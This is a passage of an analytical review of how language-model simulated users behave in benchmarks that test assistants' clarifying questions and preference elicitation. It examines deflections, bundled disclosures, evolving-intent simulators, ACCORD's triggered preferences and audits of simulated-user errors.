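VagueBench acknowledges that its simulated user is too cooperative. Real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, so the paper describes its gains as likely to be an upper bound. That is reasonable for compound questions, which the simulated user is supposed to answer in full. But the simulated user may be less cooperative than a person when a question is broad, so an assistant that asks broad questions could do better with people than the test suggests.

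### Deflections that deny a real preference

An empty reply should leave the assistant no better or worse informed. VagueBench's rules forbid deflections that contain clues to the hidden items. But "no particular preference" is a clue, and it is false when the user has a relevant preference.

Suppose the restaurant assistant asks "What should the place be like?" and the simulated user finds no matching preference on its card. It replies that it has no particular preference, and the assistant recommends a crowded noodle bar. The card lists a private room as a requirement, so the assistant loses credit even though it acted sensibly on the user's answer.

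If the simulated user chose each of the three deflections on the example card equally often, a third of its deflections would be denials like this one, and another third would tell the assistant it could stop asking.

The choice may not be even, because the language model makes it without a random number generator. The researchers also set the model's temperature to 0.1, a low setting that makes it favour its most likely wording, so some questions might get a denial nearly every time.

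If a simulated user answers only a matching question and otherwise falsely says it has no preference, the test can reward an assistant for disbelieving it and asking a narrower question. Real people who have just said they don't mind may find that question irritating.

Other deflections avoid the false statement but have their own problems. When Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask about images, they told their simulated user to respond to open-ended questions with "Ask me about one specific thing." With that reply, the simulated user tells the assistant exactly how to improve, which few people would do. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, the simulated user asks the assistant to use its best judgement, which delegates a choice that the user may care about.

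Even a matching question can get a slightly misleading answer. In the description on the restaurant card, the user would "ideally" like a private room, but in the list of hidden items the room is "required". The ready-made reply is "private room preferred". An assistant given this reply could reasonably recommend an excellent restaurant without a private room, and a scorer that treated the room as a firm requirement would mark the recommendation wrong.

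### When the card has no answer

Assistants also ask about things that aren't on the card. Pranav M R and colleagues instruct the simulated user to say it has no preference in these cases. That answer is accurate only if the person doesn't care, but an entry may also be missing because the person hasn't decided or because whoever wrote the card never thought about the question.

In their task, the card is a detailed description of a photograph. If the description doesn't mention what a pole is made of, the simulated user says it has no preference, though the omission doesn't mean any material would do. A person trying to reproduce the photograph could look at it and say the pole is wooden.

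Having the simulated user say "I don't know" instead of "no preference" just leads to a different mistake. Suppose the protein-powder card doesn't mention soy and the assistant asks whether the shopper avoids it. After "no preference", the assistant will treat soy as acceptable. After "I don't know", a careful assistant might exclude soy in case the shopper has an allergy, and so miss the test's target product. Most people without a soy allergy would say "no".

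A card can also imply an answer without stating it. For example, "no dairy" rules out whey. If the assistant asks whether whey is acceptable, a simulated user that searches its card for the word "whey" will find nothing and may say it has no preference, but the shopper would say no. This is the same failure as literal matching, except that the model has to infer the answer from the card as well as interpret the question.

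Scoring misses some of these errors because a judge normally checks only the entries on the card. An assistant that buys a powder containing soy loses no points if the card doesn't mention soy. The "no preference" reply may still have affected which product the assistant chose and how many more questions it asked. That reply would be trustworthy only if the card recorded indifference as a separate entry.

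A simulated user can also invent preferences it wasn't given. In the Mumbai conversations from Tsaknakis and colleagues, the traveller's only preference was to avoid spicy food. When GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, the traveller said it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food. It told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which asked nearly the same question, that it was particularly interested in authentic Indian dishes. Qwen then asked about Indian regions, and the traveller said it was curious about the food of Maharashtra.

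Qwen's narrow questions slowed it down, but the simulated traveller encouraged them by inventing preferences that were not on its card. Two assistants with the same task were responding to different invented preferences.

Qwen asked the traveller which types of Maharashtrian dishes it was excited to try, such as vegetarian ones or seafood, and the traveller said it wanted a variety, including both. Someone who can't eat spicy food would have had a good reason to say so then, but the traveller waited until Qwen asked about dietary restrictions.

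### An audit of 1,334 answers

Few researchers report what their simulated users reveal in response to broad and narrow questions. Pranav M R and colleagues reported this to check that their trained assistants were asking useful questions and not exploiting a talkative user.

The audit used two assistants, both trained versions of Qwen3-8B. One was trained with a patient simulated user that answered every question, and the other with an impatient one that could stop early. In the audit, both assistants questioned the patient user about 78 images, asking one question for each hidden detail, which produced 667 answers per assistant.

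A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, identified the hidden details in each answer. It then marked whether the assistant had asked for each detail specifically, asked only about its topic (as in "what does the sign look like?"), or not asked about it at all.

| | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details in an answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
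| Share of answers that revealed at least two | 31% | 20% |
| Revealed details that the assistant had named exactly | 18% | 15% |
| Revealed details that it had asked about only by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Revealed details that the user volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Share of answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |
| Share of answers that claimed no preference | 15% | 17% |

The simulated user almost never volunteered anything, but it often revealed several details at once. In one test image, a caution sign is weathered, has a black outline, and shows a black horse and buggy facing right. These count as four hidden details. If the assistant asked what the sign looked like, the user could reveal all four without volunteering any.

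This bundling supplied more than half of the details each assistant learned. If 31% of answers contained at least two details, those answers supplied at least 0.62 of the 1.06 details per answer. The same calculation for the other assistant gives at least 0.40 of 0.74. A developer who measured only volunteering would have wrongly concluded that this simulated user revealed one detail at a time.

The instructions may have allowed bundling, where the simulated user reveals several preferences in one answer. They required the user to answer only the most relevant part of a question about several specific things and to deflect open-ended questions, but they didn't cover a question about one object with several hidden properties. VagueBench's simulated user reveals everything that matches the question, so bundling there is by design.

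Bundling may also be realistic, since a person describing a sign would probably mention more than one of its features. The audit covered only simulated users, so we can't tell from it whether 31% is higher than the rate for people doing the same task.

The audit also shows that an ask-to-reveal rule doesn't have to produce literal matching. The assistants had named the exact property for fewer than one in five of the details they learned, and in most other cases naming the topic was enough. In *LexPilot*, by contrast, mentioning a legal topic rarely drew hidden facts from the simulated client. Both tests required a question before the simulated user disclosed information, so the difference must come from how the simulated users interpreted that requirement or from the kinds of questions and facts involved.

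These percentages cover only the details that the simulated user stated. If it answered the question about the sign with just "a horse and buggy", the audit would record one detail asked for by topic and wouldn't count the missing outline. The audit therefore doesn't measure how often the user failed to disclose relevant details, and some literal matching could remain. The "no preference" answers are also hard to interpret, because the audit doesn't distinguish whether the description contained no preference or the user denied one that it did contain.

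The average of 1.06 details per answer also includes repetition. Over 667 answers, it amounts to about 707 mentions, but there were only 667 hidden details. The simulated user must have stated some details more than once, unless the judge credited it with details it hadn't given. Counting only first mentions would give a lower average.

Given the same instructions, the same simulated user revealed 43% more per answer to one assistant than to the other. It also deflected three times as many questions from the assistant trained with the impatient user. A disclosure rate measured with one assistant is therefore a poor guide to how much the simulated user will disclose to another.

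Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played both the user and the judge, so it may make the same mistakes in both roles. If it wrongly treated a question as covering a detail, it could reveal the detail as the user and then approve the disclosure as the judge. Pranav M R and colleagues also audited only the trained assistants, not the untrained model, so the audit can't show whether training taught the assistants to ask questions that draw out bundles.

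## Preferences that form during the conversation

A real shopper who has never thought about pack size has no preference to report, even if the assistant's question exactly matches an entry on the simulated user's card. Rewording the question won't help. The assistant first has to give the shopper something to think about, for example by pointing out that small tubs cost more per serving.

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, and the user suggests "maybe a unique tone?" When the assistant asks what type, the user can only say "not sure, something different". The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. These failed drafts help the user more than the question did, but it still takes several more turns for the user to work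 out that they want an essay that reveals something personal but stays emotionally restrained.

A simulated user with that tone on its card would have stated it as soon as the assistant asked. Researchers have tried to prevent this by arranging preferences in a tree that the user discovers step by step, having a second model update what the user wants after each turn, and hiding a preference until the assistant mentions it.

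### A tree of preferences to discover

Kim and colleagues give the simulated user one or more trees of preferences that run from broad to specific. In a tree about the subject of a poem, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to both "a cat" and "indoors". The user starts with a few of the broadest preferences and can ask only for what it has discovered so far. After each reply from the assistant, the simulator updates that set:

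I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {p ∈ R(t) : φ(r, p) = 1}

I(t) is the set of preferences discovered by turn t, and R(t) is the set of undiscovered preferences directly below them in the trees. For an assistant reply r, φ(r, p) is 1 if r engages preference p and 0 if it doesn't. A draft engages a preference by satisfying it, and a question or suggestion engages one by raising it.

Suppose the user has discovered only "includes an animal", so R(t) contains "includes a pet". If the assistant writes a poem about a dog, the user discovers "includes a pet", and "a cat" and "indoors" become available. Asking "what type of pet?" would then change nothing, because the user could only answer with something like "maybe another type of pet?" A draft about a cat or the question "would you like a cat?" would let the user discover that preference.

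The line between these two questions is less clear than the example suggests. Under the definition, a question counts if it asks directly about an aspect of the task, and "what type of pet?" seems to do that. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, decides each case, so the same question could succeed or fail depending on how the model applies the rule.

Users can also learn from near misses. Each related option that the assistant offers adds 0.25 to a score, and each preference has a random threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6. A reply that offers a dog and a rabbit adds 0.5, which isn't enough but lowers the remaining threshold to 0.1. If the next reply offers a goldfish, it adds 0.25 and crosses the threshold. The preference is now "emerging", so the user can hint at a smaller, more domestic animal but can't yet ask for a cat. The threshold then resets, and the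 user finishes discovering the preference only after more near misses or after the assistant offers a cat.

This design also limits which preferences are given to the model that writes the user's replies. The model receives no undiscovered preferences while any discovered one remains unsatisfied. When the user has nothing else to ask for, the model receives an undiscovered preference with an instruction to express only vague dissatisfaction. It then has to write as someone unaware of information in its prompt, which many of the models in Zhang's game scenes could not do.

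The trees come from finished stories, articles and drawings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the characteristics of each work and makes them gradually more general, which gives about 27 preferences each time. Kim and colleagues asked 38 crowdworkers to check 314 links between a broader preference and a more specific one. The workers judged that 85.7% of the links stayed on the same aspect of the work, and that 85.1% of those became meaningfully more specific, so about 73% passed both checks. One failed link went from "includes additional information" to "concludes with recent news item".

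### Whether a clarifying question helps

Kim and colleagues tested assistants with and without a prompt telling them to help users discover what they want. With the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawings fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. This score excludes preferences that every assistant discovered or that none did. With the same prompt, Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

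These results partly follow from the simulator's rules, under which an open question about an undiscovered preference does not help uncover it. They also depend on the value assigned to each near miss. Averaged over writing and drawing tasks, Llama scored 44.7% without the prompt and 40.5% with it. When Kim and colleagues raised the near-miss value from 0.25 to 0.75, the scores were 50.3% and 50.8%, so the prompt no longer appeared to lower the score. This value represents how much people learn from an option they don't want, and Kim and colleagues chose it without measuring it in people. The assistants they trained with this simulator still outscored the others under both settings.

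They also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants: Qwen3-8B, the same model with the prompt, or a version trained with the simulator. The interaction was rated at least 8 out of 10 by 80% of people using the original model, 72% using the prompted model and 84% using the trained model. Each group had about 25 people, so the trained model's lead over the original is roughly one person. Participants who used the prompted model said its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", but some felt it wasted time before starting.

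This study tested the trained assistant and did not compare what simulated users and people disclosed. The transcripts do provide some evidence about one assumption, that users never abandon a preference once they have discovered it. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, in only four of the 75 conversations. Four is a minimum because they checked by hand only the conversations that a language model had flagged.

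Preferences that users rarely reverse may still have formed during the conversation. For example, someone with no view on rhyme could see a rhyming draft, like it, and prefer rhyme from then on.

### A second model that updates what the user wants

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes what the user wants in a sentence or two that changes during the conversation, rather than as a tree. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of making decisions without seeing the whole situation. Here, the assistant sees the conversation but not the user's current intent or the target, such as a particular product.

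One language model writes the user's replies, using only the current intent and the conversation. After each exchange, a second model, the intent evolver, reads the conversation and the target and rewrites the intent. It is instructed to move the intent as far towards the target as the conversation justifies, and to leave it unchanged if the last turn added nothing. The model that writes the replies never receives the target, so it can't reveal a detail before the evolver adds it to the intent.

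In one example, the target is a toy excavator truck with an electric wheel for children aged three and over. The user might begin with an abstract request ("I need something to keep him busy") or a concrete one (something exciting for a little kid who loves construction vehicles). If the assistant responded to the abstract request by suggesting toy trucks, the evolver could update the user's intent to wanting a truck.

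After every turn, the assistant also ranks 15 candidates, including the target, in a separate conversation. It recovers the task if it ranks the target first when it stops asking questions and commits to an answer. Guessing at random would succeed 6.7% of the time.

With abstract requests, 14 models recovered the task in an average of 22% of conversations about shopping, 28% about professional documents and 32% about computing tasks. With concrete requests, the averages rose to 88% for documents and 78% for computing, but only to 28% for shopping. Vague intent therefore can't explain most of the failures in shopping. The shopping candidates were real search results for the same query, and even the concrete request for a toy doesn't specify which of 15 similar trucks the user wants.

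### People in the assistant's role

Dai and colleagues also asked people to play the assistant, and these people recovered the task 48% of the time. The paper's abstract compares this with 22% to 32% for models, but the model averages come from abstract requests across three types of task. The people had only shopping tasks with concrete requests, in 50 conversations about five products. On those same products, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9% and the median model about 25%. The standard errors are 7.1 points for people and 6.0 for GLM-5.1, so people's lead over the best model could be due to chance, though their lead over the median model is clearer.

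People's lead seems to come from how they communicated. When the models read the transcripts of people's conversations and then chose a product, their median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, so people had gotten more useful information from the same simulated user than the models had.

However, people did worse than all 14 models on the study's combined reward. The reward is

1.5 × r − 0.02 × T

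where T is the number of turns and r runs from 1 if the target is ranked first to 0 if it is ranked last. For example, ranking the target first after ten turns earns 1.30, and ranking it third earns 1.09. People averaged 0.642, while the models averaged between 0.703 and 1.098. Since the penalty for 15 turns is only 0.30, people must have ranked the target very low when they didn't put it first. They may not have taken much care over the order of products they had already rejected.

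### Real users compared with the evolving simulator

To validate the simulator, Dai and colleagues recruited 75 people, 25 for each of three assistants, to play the user. Each person chose a product they had already bought on Amazon. The researchers then built a simulated user for each product, starting from a concrete request, and had it talk to the same assistant.

Averaged over the three assistants, the reward was 0.98 with people and 0.95 with simulated users, and task recovery was 40.9% and 42.0%. These averages are close partly because the simulation's errors for individual assistants were in opposite directions, as the first two columns below show. The last column gives the reward when Dai and colleagues removed the evolver, so that the simulated user's intent stayed the same throughout.

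| Assistant | Real users | Simulator with evolver | Simulator without evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

GPT-5.4 did better with people than with the simulator, and the gap of 0.17 is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3.5-9B did somewhat worse with people. The simulator would therefore have underestimated GPT-5.4's advantage over Qwen3.5-9B, putting it at 0.09 instead of 0.35.

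Dai and colleagues conclude from the last column that the evolver is essential for simulating human behaviour. The results for the two Qwen models support this, since their rewards without it rose far above the human figures. But GPT-5.4 earned 1.15 with people, 1.22 without the evolver and 0.98 with it, so its reward was closer to the human figure without the evolver. The study's ablation table gives slightly higher rewards with the evolver than its text does (1.00 for GPT-5.4), but the differences are too small to change these findings.

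The rise from 0.98 to 1.22 is fairly large. GPT-5.4 took about two fewer turns, which accounts for only 0.04 of the increase. The rest comes from ranking the target almost two places higher on average.

The ablation used shopping tasks with concrete requests, so it didn't test users who start with a vague wish. Both versions of the simulated user began with the same request. Dai and colleagues suggest that the user became too transparent without the evolver, but a user with a frozen intent also shouldn't pick up details of the target later. Perhaps the evolver sometimes dropped or blurred useful details when it rewrote the request, in which case part of the rise came from avoiding those losses rather than from revealing a preference too early.

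The comparison with people has the same limitation, because someone who has already bought a product knows what they want, or at least what they bought. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce abstract intent in people, so the study doesn't validate the part of the simulator that imitates a preference forming.

### Preferences released by a trigger

*ACCORD* uses a simpler approach, triggered preferences, such as the 19-serving pack. The assistant can trigger disclosure by naming the exact value or by showing an option that has it. In shopping scenarios, researchers chose niche product options that a user was unlikely to think of alone. In travel scenarios, a language model wrote a preference that the best option satisfied but its three closest competitors did not.

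The table gives the lowest and highest scores among five assistants with the standard prompt. A score of 1 means that the final purchase or booking satisfied every preference of that type. The table covers only runs in which the assistant completed the task.

| Type of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, not mentioned at first | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible, not mentioned at first | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
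| Unavailable, with a hidden fallback | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Flexible preferences score highest partly because an assistant gets some credit even when it doesn't satisfy them. Triggered preferences were the hardest type for every assistant in shopping, but in travel three of the five assistants scored lower on unavailable preferences. *ACCORD* incorrectly describes triggered preferences as the hardest type for every assistant in both settings.

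The shopping figures are also based on few cases. The 100 scenarios had about 35 triggered preferences in total, an average of 0.35 each. Prompting GPT-5.1 to decide before each step whether to consult the user raised its triggered score from 0.178 to 0.297, a difference of only about four preferences.

*ACCORD* also tested whether the simulated user followed its rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged replies from conversations, checking, among other things, whether the user revealed a triggered preference when it should have and withheld it otherwise.

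| Model playing the user | Setting | Withheld correctly | Revealed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Shopping | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | Travel | 95.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shopping | 100.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Travel | 99.5% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.1, which played the user in the main experiments, stayed silent in more than one in five cases where it should have revealed a preference. Its overall pass rate in shopping was still 97.4%, because that figure combines eight tests, most of which were easy for it. A second model in the simulator checked each reply, and any reply that broke the rules was regenerated, but this evidently didn't solve the problem.

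This silence can mislead an assistant just as VagueBench's deflections can, because a shopper who doesn't react to "this one comes in a 19-serving pack" seems not to care about pack size.

### How much the silent user explains

*ACCORD* doesn't estimate how much these missed disclosures lowered the triggered scores, but a rough estimate is possible. In shopping, GPT-5.1 scored 0.178 as the assistant. Suppose it satisfied triggered preferences only when the user disclosed them. A user that always disclosed them when it should would then have raised the score to 0.178 / 0.782, or about 0.23. The same calculation raises the best shopping score, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.226, to about 0.29.

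The user's silence therefore probably explains only a small part of the very low shopping scores. The assistants most likely seldom named the right value. They typically sent the user zero to four messages per run, and each message had to mention one niche option from a shop with 1.2 million products.

For travel, the calculation would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.651 to 0.87, but 0.87 is almost certainly too high. Each type of booking had only about 14 options, and the best one satisfied the triggered preference by design. An assistant that found this option through the traveller's other preferences would satisfy the triggered preference without hearing about it. Such chance matches may also explain why the travel scores are much higher than the shopping scores.

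Both estimates assume that the user had one chance to express each preference. An assistant that mentioned the 19-serving pack in three messages would give the user three chances to react, and the assistant's silence would have a smaller effect.

### Different options, different preferences

A triggered preference may already be formed before the conversation starts. One of *ACCORD*'s travellers refuses to fly with United, Alaska or American Airlines, and the card's instruction is to reveal this only if the assistant mentions the relevant information. A real traveller with this preference would almost certainly know it before seeing any flights. They would just have had no reason to mention it, and a direct question ("Are there any airlines you'd rather avoid?") would bring it out.

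Pack size is a better example of an unformed preference, but the trigger causes a different problem there. Suppose one assistant shows our shopper tubs with 19 and 38 servings, and another shows 38 and 76. A person might choose 19 from the first pair and 38 from the second, and be happy either way. The simulated shopper has a fixed preference for 19 servings in both conversations. It never states this preference to the second assistant, which loses the point for offering a tub that a person might have liked.

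The other two simulators also fix the user's final intent in advance. In Kim and colleagues' poem example, a user whose tree leads to "a cat" can't come to like the dog in the first draft and decide to keep it. Dai and colleagues let the intent take many routes, but their evolver has access to the target and steers towards it. In both simulators, the assistant can change how soon the user reaches the final intent, but it isn't supposed to change the intent itself.

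Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator models users discovering preferences rather than constructing them, since an assistant can only bring out possibilities that the user is already disposed towards. They add that the assistant has more influence over what people end up wanting when they start without any direction.

That influence is a reason for caution when using these tests. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that asking people for their preferences influences how those preferences form. An assistant that shows only expensive tubs might lead people to want one. A simulated shopper with a fixed target would either keep waiting for its 19-serving pack or accept a poor match, so the test would record a missed preference but not show how the assistant might steer real people.

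Fixed targets have a justification beyond the convenience of a known right answer. Preferences that appear to change may reflect stable tastes that a person is still learning about. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents an economic model in which people have true preferences but estimate them from what they have tried. If they have seen too little variety, their estimates can be biased or shift in ways that look like preferences being constructed. Someone whose only strawberry powder was also very sweet may decide that they dislike strawberry, when they dislike the sweetener.

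On that view, a fixed target is reasonable, but the simulated user should be able to be wrong about its own preferences. *ACCORD*'s rules and Kim and colleagues' trees don't allow this, because every preference that emerges is correct. A simulated shopper can fail to discover that it likes strawberry, but it can't wrongly conclude that it doesn't. An assistant therefore gets no credit for offering another, less sweet strawberry powder to someone who has just rejected the flavour.

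Some simulators respond to more of what the assistant does. The simulator in *Beyond expert users* (2026) divides each assistant message into questions, products and explanations, and updates the user's preferences before replying. An explanation of why small tubs cost more could therefore affect those preferences separately from a picture of a small tub. At the end, the simulated shopper chooses a product from the assistant's recommendations.

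*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) instead schedules every change before the conversation starts. A user who first asks for a restaurant in New York might switch to Brooklyn at a planned turn, whatever the assistant has suggested. The final request in each conversation is a problem from an existing test, so the answer is easy to mark. GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% when the user's request changed six times. This method measures how well an assistant keeps up with changes, but not whether it helps a user work out what they want.

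A direct test of these simulators would take people with no view on something like pack size and randomly show them different sets of options. A planted target is a fair substitute if most people end up wanting the same thing whichever set they see. If their final choices depend on the set, a simulator with one target can't match them, however gradually it reveals that target. Kim and colleagues came closest to this test by randomly assigning people to assistants that offered different drafts and suggestions. But the participants chose their own topics, and the study compared their satisfaction rather than their final preferences.

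## Contradictions and forgotten preferences across turns

A card specifies what a simulated user wants, but the language model playing the user may not follow it. Suppose our protein-powder shopper, whose card lists strawberry, types "chocolate's fine". That line could have at least four causes, and we can tell them apart only by reading the rest of the conversation.

| Event | What came before "chocolate's fine" | Test |
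|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the card | The assistant asked about flavour for the first time | The line conflicts with the card, and nothing in the conversation prompted the change |
| Forgetting a stated preference | The shopper asked for strawberry five turns earlier, and flavour has not come up since | The line conflicts with the shopper's own earlier turn, with no new information in between |
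| Accepting a violating result | The assistant offered to buy a chocolate tub | The shopper agrees to a product that visibly violates the card, without saying that the preference has changed |
| Revising for a reason | The assistant said that the chocolate version costs $14 less | New information bears on the choice, and the shopper keeps to it afterwards |

The model fails to use the earlier request for strawberry even though the request is still in its input, so "forgetting" is a loose word here.

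When it is unclear why a simulated shopper who preferred strawberry accepted chocolate, a developer can ask about flavour again in a copy of the conversation. An answer of "strawberry" suggests a lapse or a compromise, while "chocolate, since it's cheaper" suggests that the preference changed. The shopper's agreement to buy a tub that contains gluten is not an error if the assistant never mentioned the gluten.

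Deng, Li and colleagues apply a similar distinction in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests 20 assistants with simulated users who have different needs and temperaments. Under their instructions for checking the simulated users, a reasonable change of mind after an explanation is not automatically an inconsistency, but the users must keep to the facts they are given. By those rules, our shopper could switch flavour to save money, but would have to remain sensitive to gluten even if the assistant claimed that a little does no harm. A budget is harder to classify, since $45 could be all the shopper has or just what they would like to spend. The auditor must also judge which changes of mind are reasonable.

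### What the audits counted

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines about 50 conversations in which two small open-weight models played users in booking and customer-service tasks. In 33% of the failures, the simulated user forgot or confused part of its goal, for example by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In another 23%, it contradicted its instructions. One traveller was supposed not to have their credit card details, but invented some when the booking required them. In the rest, the simulated user ended the conversation at the wrong time, ran out of turns or got stuck on one part of the goal. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a simulated user fails.

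Mehri and colleagues then divided each card into parts and had a language model track them through the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of their five prompted simulators on τ-bench, satisfied 93% of preferences in airline tasks and 100% in retail. But the tracker marks a preference as satisfied once the user expresses it. A shopper who asked for strawberry and later settled for chocolate would probably still pass, so these figures measure disclosure better than consistency.

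The tracker scored rules of behaviour, such as revealing little about oneself, more strictly, counting a single lapse as a permanent failure. The same model followed 66% of these rules in airline tasks and 46% in retail. These lower scores are also less certain, because human annotators agreed with the tracker on only 72.7% of the rules, compared with 88.7% of preferences.

People have also checked simulated customers by hand. *AURA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, playing the customer, departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations on τ-bench (22%), sometimes by contradicting them or leaving out details. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, two annotators checked each conversation with a customer played by GPT-4.1. The table gives errors as a percentage of conversations.

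| Setting | Any user error | Error that prevented success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

*τ²-Bench* states in a caption that the telecom customers made no errors that prevented a task from being completed, but the table beneath the caption lists three. The paper attributes the lower error rate in telecom to the design of the tasks. These customers check and change settings on a simulated phone, so less of their behaviour depends on written instructions.

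The audits behind the airline rates of 22% and 47% used different criteria, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was the worse customer. The annotators for *τ²-Bench* also counted unnatural messages and misuse of tools. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found errors that could prevent success, such as contradictory constraints, in only 4 of 194 conversations. That is encouraging, but *τ-Knowledge* is a different kind of test and may be easier or harder for its simulated users.

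Omissions may be more common than contradictions. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests assistants that search patient records, reports why some simulations had to be rerun. The simulated user left out a required condition in 41.8% of these cases and acted outside its instructions in 15.6%.

The audit in *PersonaChatBench* looks better still, with an average of 95.7% of conversations judged valid across five kinds of task. However, GPT-6 Luna simulated most of the users and did most of the auditing, so it could overlook its own mistakes. The figure also includes users without an assigned persona, who have less to contradict. Deng and colleagues kept the failed conversations in their main results.

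### Losing track in a long task

Simulated users make more mistakes when they have more to keep track of. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated travellers 500 sets of bookings to make, each requiring 11 to 38 attempts. The instructions averaged about 929 words and specified which options to try and in what order. In one example, the traveller should have tried Monday, Tuesday and then Wednesday, but skipped to Friday when Monday was unavailable.

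Teja and colleagues call this goal drift, which includes skipping a step, switching to a fallback too early and doing tasks out of order. When Qwen3 235B played the traveller, goal drift made up half of the errors in failed conversations. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers did not check them against human judgement.

Qwen3 235B, playing the traveller, completed 92.8% of the workflows correctly when the assistant restated the details of each attempt, but only 62.8% when the assistant just named the task that had succeeded or failed. In one workflow, the traveller had five car models to try for a taxi. It gave up after three when the replies left out the details, but reached the fourth, which was available, when they included them. The researchers suggest that the traveller relied on the assistant's replies to remember what it had already tried.

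An elicitation test could have the same problem. An assistant that regularly summarizes the user's preferences ("so that's strawberry, under $45") may get more consistent answers than one that doesn't, and score higher without asking better questions. Summaries may help people too, so the higher score may reflect a real benefit, but Teja and colleagues tested only simulated users.

### A personality trait that changes preferences

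Developers often add personality traits to a card to make simulated users more varied. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that such a trait can change what the user accepts. They studied simulators that browse recommended films or CDs page by page, choose items and decide when to stop. Each simulated user had a set of tastes and an activity level meant to control only how long the user browsed.

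The researchers switched simulated users from low to high activity without changing their tastes. The users then browsed more pages and chose items that matched their tastes less well, even on the same page. The table shows average satisfaction with films for Agent4Rec, one of the two simulators.

| Films recommended | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| Half good matches | 3.18 | 7.44 |
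| One in ten a good match | 3.06 | 6.51 |

High-activity users were more satisfied with the poor list than low-activity users were with the better one. A developer who tested two recommenders on different mixes of users could therefore pick the worse one. Changing the users' taste for variety, or their tendency to agree with other people's ratings, raised satisfaction by less than 0.2 points in the same simulator.

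Real users showed the opposite pattern, with more active people giving lower average ratings. The correlation was moderate for films (−0.37) but close to zero for CDs (−0.07). Active users may be stricter, or they may already have seen the films they expected to like. These correlations compare different people, while the experiment changed one trait in the same simulated user, so the correlations don't show how a real person's ratings would change if that person became more active.

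The study involved browsing rather than conversation, but a trait on an instruction card could have a similar effect. If a developer described our shopper as "easy-going" to make its messages friendlier, the shopper might also start accepting chocolate. Running the same card with and without the trait would show whether this happens.

### A user that never compromises

Developers can try to prevent lapses by telling the simulated user to insist on its preferences. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants learn, over 20 sessions, how a user likes to work. Each simulated user has three preferences about the assistant's replies, such as bullet points or a limit of three sentences. The prompt calls them "NON-NEGOTIABLE" and requires the user to enforce them once the assistant understands the problem. Before every message, the model playing the user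 must also write down whether the assistant satisfied each preference.

If a reply violates a preference, the simulated user must ask for a correction and do nothing else until it gets one. It can't answer questions, end the conversation or use the reply to improve its draft solution. A correct answer in four sentences doesn't help a user who wanted three. The researchers acknowledge that real people might still use such an answer, but they chose this rule so that the score would depend more directly on whether the assistant follows preferences. They also left out coding tasks because the simulated user struggled to behave as instructed.

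Nineteen people tried a similar task, but they were told to adopt preferences and make sure the assistant followed them, so the study can't show how many violations people would tolerate on their own. A shopper following these rules would refuse to discuss price until the assistant withdrew the chocolate tub, whereas a person might buy the tub if it was cheap enough.

### Inconsistency in people

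People are inconsistent too. The mother who wanted to avoid antibiotics accepted them without objecting, and many of the casino gamblers ranked the same two bets differently depending on the question. But researchers found only four genuine reversals in the writing study with 75 people. How often people change their minds evidently depends on the task and on what counts as a change.

People also make mistakes in the kind of test the audits covered. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) attributes a larger share of errors to human users than to simulated ones, and explains this by ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), assistants succeeded in 61% of τ²-bench conversations with people, and in 75% after the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the test environment. Human users caused 21% of the failures in their conversations, compared with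 35% for a simple simulator based on Llama 3.1 8B.

A simulated user that never makes a mistake would therefore be unrealistic, but matching the human error rate isn't enough. People probably compromise more readily on flavour than on an ingredient that makes them ill. A simulated user that abandoned both preferences equally often could have a realistic error rate and still reward the wrong assistant. Teja and colleagues also note that real users go back on earlier steps, which their measure would count as a failure.

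### When following the user lowers the score

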